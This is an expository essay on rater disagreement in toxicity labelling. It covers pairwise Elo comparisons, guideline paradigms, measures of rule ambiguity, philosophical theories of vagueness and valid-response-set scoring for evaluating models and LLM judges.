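Comparing pairs of comments avoids this, because a rater who only has to say which of two comments is more toxic doesn't need a cut-off. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) proposes combining the answers with the Elo system, best known for ranking chess players. Each comment has a rating, R, and wins a comparison if the rater calls it the more toxic of the two. The chance that comment A will beat comment B is

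E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by k(S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and k is the largest possible change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With k set to 20, a comment gains 10 points for beating an equally rated one and about 18 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

In the paper's simulation of 512 items, the advantage of comparisons over three-vote majorities grew as the raters' cut-offs varied more. When raters instead differed in how they perceived the items, the two methods did equally well with the same number of tasks, and comparisons did better only when raters made more of them.

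Comparisons remove differences in raters' cut-offs but not in their criteria. If the 100 raters from the earlier example compared only the sneer (X) and the rude birthday greeting (Y), the 40 who go by intent would call X worse and the other 60 would call Y worse, so Y's rating would settle about 70 points above X's. The ratings would be the same if all 100 used one criterion but split 60 to 40 because they found the choice difficult.

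Someone still has to decide which ratings count as toxic. The simulation uses the average rating as the threshold, so a message's label depends on the other messages in the dataset. If most of them are friendly, a mildly rude one would be labelled toxic.

For N comments, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to N log N, so 10,000 comments need about 13 times as many comparisons as 1,000. In a trial that supported this growth rate, real raters compared 41 Twitter conversations by how much the participants disagreed. The trial did not test whether comparisons produce better labels than votes.

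### One view or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should first decide whether they want all raters to apply the same rule. Descriptive guidelines ask raters for their own opinions, which suits a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view and ask raters to apply it, which suits a company training a filter to enforce its policy. The paper argues that builders who never choose end up with labels that neither reflect raters' opinions properly nor follow one rule consistently.

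To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | the same as the prescriptive group | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

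The control group's results give reason to doubt that a definition will be enough. These raters disagreed as much as those who gave their own opinions, and largely about the same posts. The question implied that there were criteria, but the raters seem to have used their own.

The detailed guidelines probably didn't work just by making everyone answer no. The figures imply that the less common answer made up about a fifth of the labels in the descriptive and control groups, and still about a sixth in the prescriptive group. But the experiment can't show which part of the guidelines helped, because detailed guidelines can settle both criteria and cut-offs.

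Missing context is still a problem when raters are asked for their opinions. If half of them think "Send the whole lot back" is about bins and the other half think it is about refugees, the survey has collected opinions on two different comments. Röttger and colleagues also point out that representing a population's views on even one text takes dozens or hundreds of raters. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A builder who pays to collect this range of opinion discards it by taking a majority vote.

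### Testing a rule before raters use it

Newer work tries to measure how unclear a written rule is, so that its author can fix it early. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took 56 rules for chatbots from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open language models then judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule. The measure of disagreement is entropy,

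H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of judges who say that the response complies. It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to agree on more than half of the conversations.

The team then had a model rewrite five unclear rules. To measure the effect, they gave a single judge model 12 instructions for interpreting a rule, based on the principles courts use to interpret laws. For example, the judge had to read the rule narrowly under one instruction and broadly under another. Average entropy was between 0.27 and 0.41 for the original rules and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the rewritten ones.

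One original rule required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version requires only that a response not "promote or condone" them. A strict reader could say that a recipe for lentil soup breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture. The new version causes less disagreement because the recipe clearly doesn't condone torture. But the new version is also weaker, since a neutral account of how a torture device works might satisfy it and break the original. Most of the seven people who compared the rules saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that an editor can weaken a policy without noticing while trying to make it clearer.

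Disagreement between models may not match disagreement between people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* compares the two using a score called DELTA, which measures how much raters disagree when they apply a policy to concrete cases. Each case scores 4x(1 − x), where x is the raters' average judgment of whether the policy permits it, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). An even split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores 0.36. The policy's score is the average over the cases.

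The study used 20 campus speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, and 30 American adults judged each policy. A language model also simulated raters with different roles and values, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Asking a model directly to rate how ambiguous each policy was gave much worse results. A model can therefore give a rough early warning of ambiguity, but it can't replace a trial with people.

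Someone writing toxicity guidelines could run a trial of this kind by having ten people apply a draft to 30 difficult comments. Kappa, entropy and DELTA don't show why people disagree, so she would still have to find out whether the draft needs a clearer criterion or a clearer cut-off.

### The case against settling everything

Raters can agree perfectly by following a bad rule. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline that tells raters to label a comment derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one correct answer, so careful raters will never disagree. But if the list is poor, the labels won't show which comments are derogatory. The rule would label as derogatory a comment that quotes a slur to complain about it, and would probably miss "Bless you for trying, dear. Thinking isn't for everyone."

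A written cut-off is also somebody's value judgment. A builder who draws the line at "You're useless at this" decides that people must put up with milder insults. Drawing it lower means deciding that a site should hide more of what people say. She can survey how many people would accept each line, but the results won't show which line is right. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one view can mean disregarding minority opinions, particularly if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

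When a language model is the rater, it can make these judgments without anyone noticing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of several legitimate meanings of a term and answers as if it were the only one. After a new state law banned library books that depict "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for them. The Bible is a classic borderline case, but someone who gets only a yes or no doesn't learn that the case was close or that the term has other reasonable interpretations. The answer also looks like a neutral application of the law, although it depends on a value judgment.

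The same thing can happen when a builder replaces her panel with one model. Her 40 raters split 20 to 20 over the timetable comment, but a model would return a single label, and later users couldn't tell that anyone might object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that researchers will treat such labels as the truth in later work.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise the attempt to rewrite rules until models agree. The five judge models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations about whether a response showed a desire only for humanity's benefit. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency to reduce, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity. They think it might be worse if all the models gave the same answer, because that would hide the disagreement.

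This is a good argument against hiding disagreement, but a moderator has to either delete a comment or keep it. If the rule doesn't settle the case, the moderator will decide by a private standard that nobody else can examine. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines let people see and challenge the view behind the labels. The value judgment in a cut-off is therefore a reason to write the cut-off down. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they say that a model often has to apply one meaning to be useful, and part of their complaint is that nobody can see or contest which meaning was chosen.

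A better reason for leaving some rules open is that a broad rule can cover kinds of abuse its writers didn't foresee. The study of DELTA found little sign that vague wording wins support from opposing sides, which is another reason people give for using it. In four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, less clear proposals didn't reliably attract more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with statements that scored as less clear. These are only correlations, and the clarity scores came from simulated raters.

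Moderators can also decide a case and record that it was close. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy, who can decide it and clarify the wording. Dataset builders can keep a similar record by storing each rater's answer next to the final label.

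### When to settle an item and when to leave it open

The right choice depends mostly on what the labels are for. Guerdan and colleagues point out that people regard many of the safety tasks models need to be tested on as inherently subjective, so dropping every disputed item is rarely a good option.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters lack a fact that the finished system will have | Give them the fact and label the item again. |
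| Raters lack a fact that the finished system will lack too | Leave the item open. A filter that sees only "Send the whole lot back" can't know what the lot is. |
| The builder wrote the unclear text herself | Rewrite it, and check that the new version still tests the same thing. |
| The purpose of the dataset favours one criterion | Name it in the question. |
| Several criteria matter | Ask about each one separately. |
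| Someone has to act on the label, for example by deleting a comment | Set a cut-off with worked examples, publish it with the reasons for it, and keep the individual answers. |
| The aim is to learn what people think | Supply the context, leave the criterion and cut-off open, recruit many raters, and don't reduce their answers to a majority vote. |
| The writer was ambiguous on purpose, or nobody can recover the missing fact | Let raters mark every answer they find reasonable. |

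## Whether a borderline item has a correct label

Some remarks remain borderline even when raters have full context and an agreed criterion. A dataset builder may have left the cut-off open to collect raters' own opinions. If she then scores a model on these remarks, she has to decide whether the correct label is "toxic", "not toxic", both or neither. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about words like "heap" and "bald".

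### The sorites argument

Suppose the builder lines up 200 remarks, each barely more hurtful than the one before. Here are five of them:

| Place | Remark |
|---|---|
| 1 | "I don't think that's right" |
| 99 | "That's a dumb idea" |
| 100 | "That's a really dumb idea" |
| 101 | "That's a really, really dumb idea" |
| 200 | "I hope you die" |

The first remark isn't toxic. It seems that if one remark isn't toxic, the next isn't either, since an extra "really" can't make the difference. But if we apply that principle 199 times, we have to conclude that "I hope you die" isn't toxic.

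Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for "heap". *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) gives an ancient version. A man with no hair is bald, and one more hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so a man with a million hairs is bald.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry, a sorites argument needs a series ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Here that dimension is how much a remark hurts. Raters with different criteria would order the remarks differently, so there would be no single series.

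The computer scientist Halpern (2018) notes in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* that most writers reject the principle about small steps. They disagree about what is wrong with it, and therefore about the remarks in the middle. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call remark 100 toxic. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the philosophers' views, which were about language in general.

| View | Main claim | Correct label for remark 100 | Are both answers correct? |
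|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a sharp line, but nobody can know where | One of the two, but nobody can know which | No |
| Supervaluationism | A label is true only if it holds wherever the line could reasonably go | Neither | No |
| Degree theories | A label can be partly true | Each is partly true | Only partly |
| Permissible variation | Competent people may draw the line in different places | Either will do | Both are acceptable |
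| Faultless disagreement | People can contradict each other without either being at fault | Left open | Neither rater need be at fault |

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that one of the 199 steps does cross the line. Remark 87 might be harmless and remark 88 toxic, although nobody could ever find this out. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, explains our ignorance by how words get their meanings. If English speakers had been very slightly more tolerant, "toxic" would have had a slightly different meaning, and remark 88 would have fallen on the other side. Speakers couldn't have told the two meanings apart. A rater who calls remark 88 toxic is therefore right, but she could so easily have been wrong that she doesn't know it. (Roy Sorensen has defended epistemicism too.)

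On the epistemic view of vagueness, one side of every yes-or-no split is mistaken. *The epistemic conception of vagueness* (Wright, 1995) describes how epistemicists attribute even irreducible conflicts between speakers to ignorance. The majority may be wrong, and adding raters may not help, because they can't find the line either. Under epistemicism, a borderline item has a single correct label, but that label can't be used for scoring if nobody can know what it is.

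*Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr 2005) sets out a version of one of Williamson's arguments in which speakers who know everything are told to say "yes" if and only if an object is a heap. If they all obey, either all of them say yes or none do. By the same reasoning, a panel of all-knowing raters would never split over remark 100. Dorr replies that if the object is a borderline heap, it may be indeterminate whether any speaker has obeyed, so there is no reason to expect them to answer alike. This reply seems fair, because the argument works only if the instruction already has one correct answer.

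Dorr also reports that Williamson answers the problem of evenly balanced use by making falsehood the default. This is weak support for treating "not toxic" as the correct label when a vote is tied, and neither of them draws that conclusion. A hundred answers to one question are a tiny part of how people use "toxic". And if the question had been "Is this remark acceptable?", a tie would, by the same rule, make "acceptable" false.

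### True wherever the line goes

Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that a proposition is vague because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is ignorant (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under Fine's supervaluationism, which makes this idea exact, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, and false if it is false on every one.

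Suppose the line between non-toxic and toxic could reasonably go anywhere between remarks 80 and 120. Remark 50 isn't toxic and remark 150 is, wherever the line goes. Remark 100 is toxic on some lines and not on others, so neither label is true. The principle about small steps is false, because every line separates two neighbouring remarks. But no single pair is separated by every line, so we needn't believe that any particular step makes a remark toxic.

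Two borderline labels can still be wrong together. In Fine's example, a blob is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "The blob is pink and red" is false. Similarly, "Remark 100 is toxic and remark 101 isn't" is false wherever we draw the line for toxicity. A dataset with that pair of labels contains a definite mistake, even though neither label is definitely wrong on its own. Majority votes from two different panels could easily produce such a pair.

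*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) argues that supervaluationism is the only logically correct approach for finding statements that stay true under all possible choices. A builder could use it to identify labels that no later choice of cut-off would overturn.

She would first have to decide which lines are admissible, and that is vague too. If the line can go at remark 80, it is hard to see why it can't go at 79. She also can't treat every rater's answers as an admissible line, because raters make mistakes. If each rater independently makes mistakes on 5% of remarks, 100 raters will all agree about a clear remark only about 0.6% of the time, so a split vote doesn't show that a remark is borderline.

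### Partly toxic

Degree theorists, such as Nicholas Smith, think that a statement can be partly true. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) describes fuzzy logic as the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists. In fuzzy logic, each remark belongs to the set of toxic remarks to some degree between 0 and 1, and "This remark is toxic" is true to the same degree. If the degree rises evenly from 0 for remark 1 to 1 for remark 200, each step adds about 0.005. Every step of the sorites argument is then almost completely true, but the small shortfalls in truth add up over the whole series.

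If it is only partly true that a remark is toxic, a majority vote would round that up to "toxic" or down to "not toxic". Sixty votes out of 100 would not make remark 100 toxic to degree 0.6, because the share of votes depends on the panel as well as the remark. Suppose two of the four raters Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev call "You're useless at this" toxic, and Ana does not. Without Ana, the share would rise to two of three, though the remark would be no worse. And if all 100 raters thought a remark was only mildly toxic but answered yes, the share would be 100%.

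Halpern suggests taking a statement's degree of truth to be the fraction of people for whom it is true. But he points out that such fractions don't follow the usual rules of fuzzy logic, in which "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two. If "toxic" is true of remark 100 to degree 0.6 and "not toxic" to degree 0.4, fuzzy logic makes "toxic and not toxic" true of it to degree 0.4, even if no rater accepts that it is both.

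A number like 0.6 is also suspiciously exact. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) points out that giving "VM is tall" an exact degree of truth is a very strong claim, because it rules out every other degree. It would be odd to know exactly how true it is that a remark is toxic when we can't classify the remark as toxic or not.

### Disagreement without a mistake

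Halpern describes work by the philosopher Diana Raffman on colour patches that run gradually from red to orange. People who judge two neighbouring patches together will give both the same colour name, but they may call a middle patch "red" when it is beside one neighbour and "orange" when it is beside the other. The name they choose can also depend on which colours they have already seen and how tired they are.

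Remark 100 might likewise get one label beside remark 99 and another beside remark 101. If the meaning of "toxic" lets people draw the line anywhere within certain limits, neither label has to be a mistake, and two raters can disagree without either being wrong. A majority vote then shows which of two acceptable labels more raters chose, but not that the other raters were wrong.

Others, including Max Kölbel, speak of "faultless disagreement". Wright's version concerns how people reach their verdicts. According to the abstract of *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, when two people disagree about a definite case, at least one must have fallen short in some way, but in a borderline case both verdicts can be "unexceptionable". That doesn't make both verdicts true, since someone who trusts a clock that stopped overnight may be blameless and still wrong about the time. An epistemicist could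 therefore agree that both raters are faultless and still insist that one is wrong.

If both answers are literally correct, then remark 100 is toxic and also isn't. Some philosophers, called subvaluationists, accept this. They count a sentence as true if it is true from at least one admissible perspective (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026, *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*). Fine objects that making a sentence more precise should preserve its truth-value. Since we could make a borderline sentence either true or false, he concludes that it was neither to begin with, though he allows that the dispute may be purely verbal.

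Guerdan and colleagues' valid response set contains the answers that are correct on some reasonable interpretation, so it doesn't depend on whether a borderline item has a correct label. A supervaluationist can put both answers in the set and still deny that either is correct without qualification.

Halpern avoids the contradiction by making truth relative to a person. He describes a situation as

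(o, s₁, …, sₙ)

where o stands for the objective facts, here the words and their context, and sᵢ for the state of rater i. That state can include her cut-off, how the remark strikes her and how many questions she has already answered. Remark 100 can then be toxic for Dev and not for Ana. It is definitely toxic for Ana only if it would be toxic for her in every state she could be in, given the same facts.

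Reports about the same facts can vary. Halpern imagines a robot that tastes coffee with an unreliable sensor. A cup with 16 grains of sugar may give a reading of 1 on one occasion and 2 on another. A rater who answers all 200 questions in a row will switch from no to yes at a point that depends on her state at the time. Halpern suspects that people accept the principle about small steps because they imagine answering one question for the first time and then the next, when they would probably give the same answer to both.

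Williamson, by contrast, holds that two people with exactly the same measurements are either both thin or both not thin, whoever is judging. If Halpern is right, the builder can't mark a rater wrong without knowing that rater's standard, and also has to decide whose standard a model should meet.

### Why 60 votes aren't a 60% chance

The 60 votes don't show that remark 100 has a 60% chance of being toxic either. For a supervaluationist, there is no hidden answer for the chance to be about. Epistemicists do believe in one, so suppose they are right and that both answers are equally likely before the vote. Suppose also that the raters judge independently, each with the same chance p of being right whichever answer is true. If y raters say yes and n say no, the odds that the remark is toxic are

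(p / (1 − p))^(y − n)

| Each rater's chance of being right | Chance it is toxic if 3 of 5 say yes | Chance it is toxic if 60 of 100 say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 99.97% |

The same 60–40 split can therefore mean anything from an even chance to near certainty. If raters can't detect the line at all, as epistemicists seem to think about borderline cases, the votes are no evidence of which side the remark is on. Raters who share a habit of drawing the line too high or too low also aren't independent in the way the formula requires.

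The votes estimate the chance that another rater, recruited in the same way, would say yes. A small panel gives only a rough estimate. A vote of three yeses out of five is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all such raters saying yes.

### Whose line a majority vote picks

List and colleagues treat the theories as ways of combining verdicts from different perspectives, which could be raters or possible places to draw the line. If the perspectives differ only in where they put one cut-off, a majority vote gives the same labels as the perspective with the middle cut-off. With Ana, Ben and Chloe as the panel, the majority labels for their four comments match Ben's because his cut-off is in the middle. These labels are consistent, but a panel with more people like Ana would have called fewer comments toxic.

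This works only when there is one cut-off to disagree about. Suppose three raters all accept that a comment is hateful if it attacks someone and is about a protected group:

| Rater | Does it attack someone? | Is it about a protected group? | Is it hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

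Every rater has followed the rule, but the majority labels violate it. List and colleagues prove that accepting only answers with more than two thirds of the votes would prevent this kind of contradiction among three linked questions. But some questions would then get no label, including all three here.

### Raters with a slider

Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021), in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, compared theories of vagueness with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples whose labels count as correct. Epistemicism holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary we cannot know, which conflicts with supervised learning because training treats the boundary as known. Supervaluationism also conflicts with it, because it holds that borderline examples have no true label. They think theories with several degrees of truth can sometimes fit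 supervised learning, as can theories in which a vague word's meaning depends on context, if the model receives that context.

They also had people answer questions about photographs, such as "Is it cloudy?", by moving a slider between no and yes. Ten people judged each photograph. These raters mostly agreed even about borderline skies, which they placed near the middle. A model trained on ordinary labels gave a confident yes or no for such skies. For "sunny", the model was right about 99.67% of the photographs on which earlier raters had been unanimous, but only 69.78% of the rest.

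A forced choice can make people who agree look divided. If everyone thinks the sky is somewhat cloudy but must say whether it is cloudy, some will answer yes and others no. In *Vagueness without Ignorance*, Dorr gives the example of a glass that is two-thirds full. People asked whether it is "pretty full" don't want to say yes or no. Dorr thinks this reluctance doesn't come from ignorance, since someone who knew all the relevant facts would be just as reluctant.

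The agreement on the slider may be somewhat exaggerated, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded people who were on the same side of the slider as the others less than 75% of the time and rescaled each person's scores. People may also agree more about clouds than about insults. A slider set to the middle could mean "partly" or "I'm not sure", and degree theorists and epistemicists would interpret it very differently.

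### Ambiguous items are different

An ambiguous item can produce the same 60–40 split, but each of its readings may have a definite answer. List and colleagues mention a nineteenth-century court case in New York, in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 from a man for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The man owed the money if "fish" had its everyday sense at the time, which covered all sea creatures, but not if it had its scientific sense, which excluded whales. Whale oil wasn't a borderline case in either sense. The court had to choose between them, and chose the everyday one.

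Fine shows the difference between vagueness and ambiguity with two invented words for numbers. The vague word applies to numbers above 15, doesn't apply to numbers below 13, and has no rule for the rest. The ambiguous word has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14". Whether the vague word applies to 15 is therefore undefined, while the ambiguous word applies to 15 under its second definition but not its first. Fine compares vagueness to an unfinished picture and ambiguity to several pictures on top of each other.

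Someone who writes "William is such a Cheesehead!" usually has a specific meaning in mind, which raters don't know. It makes sense to ask how likely the hostile meaning is, but the votes don't measure that. For the same sentence by the same writer, a panel of 60 Dutch and 40 American raters might split 60–40, and a panel of five Dutch and 95 American raters might split 5–95.

Halpern similarly separates two reasons why people's reports vary. People may disagree about whether something is red because there is no objective standard for "red". They may also disagree about whether a stadium holds a certain number of people because crowds are hard to count, even though there is a correct number that someone could find out.

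Raters can also split when nothing is vague or ambiguous. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, imagine a speaker who calls squares "rhombus" half the time and "rectangle" the other half. Both words are precise, and a square is a clear case of each. Similarly, if raters must choose between "racist" and "sexist" for a comment that plainly insults Black women as both Black and female, they may split evenly although both labels are correct. For that comment, the builder only needs a question that lets raters choose both.

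## Scoring models on items with more than one correct label

If both answers to "William is such a Cheesehead!" are reasonable, a model shouldn't lose a mark for giving either one. The usual score takes the mark away whenever the model disagrees with the majority of raters. In 2024, Guerdan and colleagues proposed comparing the model's answer with the item's valid response set instead, meaning every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the task. The two scores are

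gold-label score = P(model's answer = gold label)

valid-set score = P(model's answer is in the valid response set)

where P is the share of items in the test. For an item with one correct answer, the two scores agree as long as the gold label is right. For "Cheesehead", the set contains both yes and no, so the model can't be wrong.

Suppose a model labels 100 comments as toxic or not, 30 of the comments are indeterminate, and every gold label is a valid answer.

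| | Comments | Model matches the gold label | Model's answer is in the valid set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Both answers correct | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| **All** | **100** | **78** | **93** |

The model scores 78% when only the gold label counts as correct and 93% when any label in the valid set does. The 15-point difference comes from the indeterminate comments on which the model disagreed with the majority.

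The choice of score can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model matches the gold label on 58 of the 70 clear comments and 24 of the other 30. It scores 82% by gold label, ahead of the first model, but 88% by valid set, behind the first model. The second model is better at predicting which of two acceptable labels most raters chose, but worse at labelling the clear comments.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the two scores on random data, which they generated from a diagram of how instructions, raters and models produce answers. The gold-label score underestimated the model's true performance, and the error grew with the share of indeterminate items. This result is more or less guaranteed, because if every gold label is in its valid set, any answer that matches the label is also in the set, so the gold-label score can't exceed the other score. The experiment doesn't measure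 the size of the gap for real toxicity labels.

The gold-label score can be too high if the majority has made mistakes. If raters got five of the 63 clear comments wrong and the model made the same mistakes, its true score would be 88%, not 93%.

### When nobody knows the sets

Working out the valid set of labels for every item takes a lot of effort and is practical only for a fixed test that people will reuse. Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to calculate a range of possible scores from partial knowledge.

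The "prevalence bound" uses only the share of items that are indeterminate, which the builder can estimate by examining a random sample. In the example, she knows that 30 of the 100 comments are indeterminate but not which ones. The model disagreed with the gold label on 22 comments. If all 22 are indeterminate, none is a mistake, so the true score could be as high as 100%. If none of the 22 is indeterminate, all are mistakes, so it could be as low as 78%.

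The "partition bound" requires her to separate the comments that have one correct answer from those that may have more. If she knows which 30 are doubtful, the seven disagreements among the other 70 must be mistakes, and the range narrows to 78–93%. The lower end stays at 78% because the doubtful comments may all have only one correct answer. If she were certain that both answers were correct on all 30, the score would be exactly 93%.

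The prevalence bound is of little use for assessing a good model, because its upper end is always 100% once there are at least as many indeterminate comments as disagreements between the model and the gold label. Here the model has 22 disagreements, so the bound would run from 78% to 88% if only ten comments were indeterminate, but its upper end would be 100% if 22 or more were. For a model with a gold-label score of 95%, the upper end reaches 100% when just 5% of the comments are indeterminate.

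The partition bound was much narrower in the simulation, but it is reliable only if the items are sorted correctly. Guerdan and colleagues suggest a shortcut, which is to rank items by how far raters (or models) agree and treat everything below some level of agreement as indeterminate. But a panel from Wisconsin might agree about "Cheesehead", and the shortcut would then wrongly class it as clear. If three of the seven supposed mistakes were comments like this, the true score could be as high as 96%, which is outside the range. The shortcut can also class clear items as indeterminate. In the neighbourhood forum example, nine of the 60 disputed comments were disputed only because of slips.

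### What forced choice leaves out

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which a rater must pick exactly one answer. A builder can learn more about which labels are valid for each item by using the response-set format, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, they can mark yes, no or both.

Suppose 30% of raters think yes is the only reasonable answer to "Is this comment toxic?", 40% think no is the only reasonable answer, and 30% think both are reasonable. If raters in the last group always pick no when they have to choose one answer, only 30% of raters will answer yes, although 60% find yes reasonable.

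Very different groups of raters could produce the same 30%:

| Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Either is reasonable | What those who accept either pick | Yes under forced choice | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | always no | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | yes a third of the time | 30% | 70% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | yes 30% of the time | 30% | 100% |

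In 2025, Guerdan and colleagues described how a group's opinions turn into the votes that a builder sees. Their model has three parts:

O = F(Eθ)

θ lists the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully. E describes how lapses of attention change those sets, and F describes how raters pick one answer from their final set. O is the resulting share of votes for each answer.

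In the 30–40–30 example, θ is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). If nobody makes mistakes, E changes nothing and F assigns no to everyone who accepts either answer, so O is 30% yes and 70% no. If one in ten of the people who accept only yes misreads the comment and marks only no, the shares become (0.27, 0.43, 0.30) and the yes vote falls to 27%.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions of response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) can fit the same forced-choice votes. On a yes-or-no question, the votes supply only the share of yeses. Even if raters make no errors, that share depends on three unknowns: the share who accept only yes, the share who accept only no, and how often the rest pick yes. Recruiting more raters doesn't help. If 30% vote yes, a million votes would fix that figure very precisely, but the share who find yes reasonable could still be anywhere between 30%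 and 100%.

What she needs to know is how many of the people who picked no would also have accepted yes. If that share is β (a different quantity from the item position in the mixture model), and y is the share who picked yes, then

share who find yes reasonable = y + β(1 − y)

In the example, 30 of the 70 people who picked no would have accepted yes, so β is about 0.43, and the share who would accept yes is 0.30 + 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.60. She can estimate β by asking some of the raters the question in both formats.

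Response sets don't capture ambiguity that a rater hasn't noticed. The American and the Dutch rater might each mark only one answer for "Cheesehead". To include both answers in the valid set, the builder has to combine sets from different people and decide how many of them must find an answer reasonable. In the 30–40–30 example, a threshold of half lets in both answers, while a threshold of two thirds lets in only "no". A very low threshold would let in slips, such as the one rater in 40 who called "Cheers, that sorted it" toxic. Response sets are meant to deal with vague labels, but they also need a cut-off, and raters may differ in how readily they call an answer reasonable.

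Collecting response sets may also take raters more effort, and so cost more. A simpler solution for yes-or-no questions is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both yes and no are reasonable, which collects the same information. Raters need this instruction because otherwise they will use "maybe" in different ways.

### Choosing a model to act as judge

Evaluators who want a language model to rate other models' outputs usually choose the one that agrees best with people. Forced choice can lead them to the wrong one. Take the people from the 30–40–30 example and two invented judges, each asked about the same comment many times:

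| | Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Yes under forced choice | Find yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A finds the same answers reasonable as people do, and equally often. They differ only in which answer they pick when both seem reasonable: Judge A picks yes and people pick no. Judge B never accepts both answers. Under forced choice, Judge B matches people perfectly and Judge A is 30 points off, so an evaluator would choose Judge B. But if a site hides a comment when at least half of its raters find "toxic" a reasonable label, people and Judge A would hide this one, while Judge B would leave it up.

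Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much this matters with nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. The judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. That was the largest gap they found, so the usual gap is presumably smaller.

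An earlier version of the study, with eight models, describes the mechanism in more detail. Its tasks included rating the toxicity, fluency, relevance and factual consistency of text. Guerdan and colleagues put each question to each model ten times in both formats. They then tested the models on content filtering, where a model should hide the same outputs that people would, and on prevalence estimation, where it should find the same share of outputs toxic, for example, as people would.

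The models differed a great deal in how they chose between two answers they judged reasonable. When they assessed whether summaries were fluent, their values of β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement with people's votes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

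However, the eight-model version had no response sets from people. It calculated what these would have been from people's forced-choice votes, using different values of β from the range the models showed. The results therefore show how far forced choice could mislead an evaluator if people resolve these cases as models do, but not whether they do. The 31% in the final version may depend on the same assumption.

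An evaluator can answer it for her own task with fairly little data. In the same version, 100 paired ratings, collected in both formats, were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full knowledge of the response sets.

The method uses a single β for every item in a task, which seems doubtful for toxicity. A rater who notices both readings of "Send the whole lot back" may pick yes to be safe, since one reading is hateful. The same rater might pick no for "You clearly can't read a map", because hiding such a mild insult seems excessive. An average β would then be wrong for both comments. The method also assumes that raters who accept the same answers choose between them in the same way, and Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may not.

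### What a valid-set score can hide

When the only answers are yes and no, both count as correct on an indeterminate item, so every model gets the point. In the 100-comment example, 30 of the model's 93 points came from indeterminate items and 63 from the rest. A model that flipped a coin for every comment would score about 65% by valid set, compared with 50% by gold label. If an evaluator classified every comment as indeterminate, any model would score 100%.

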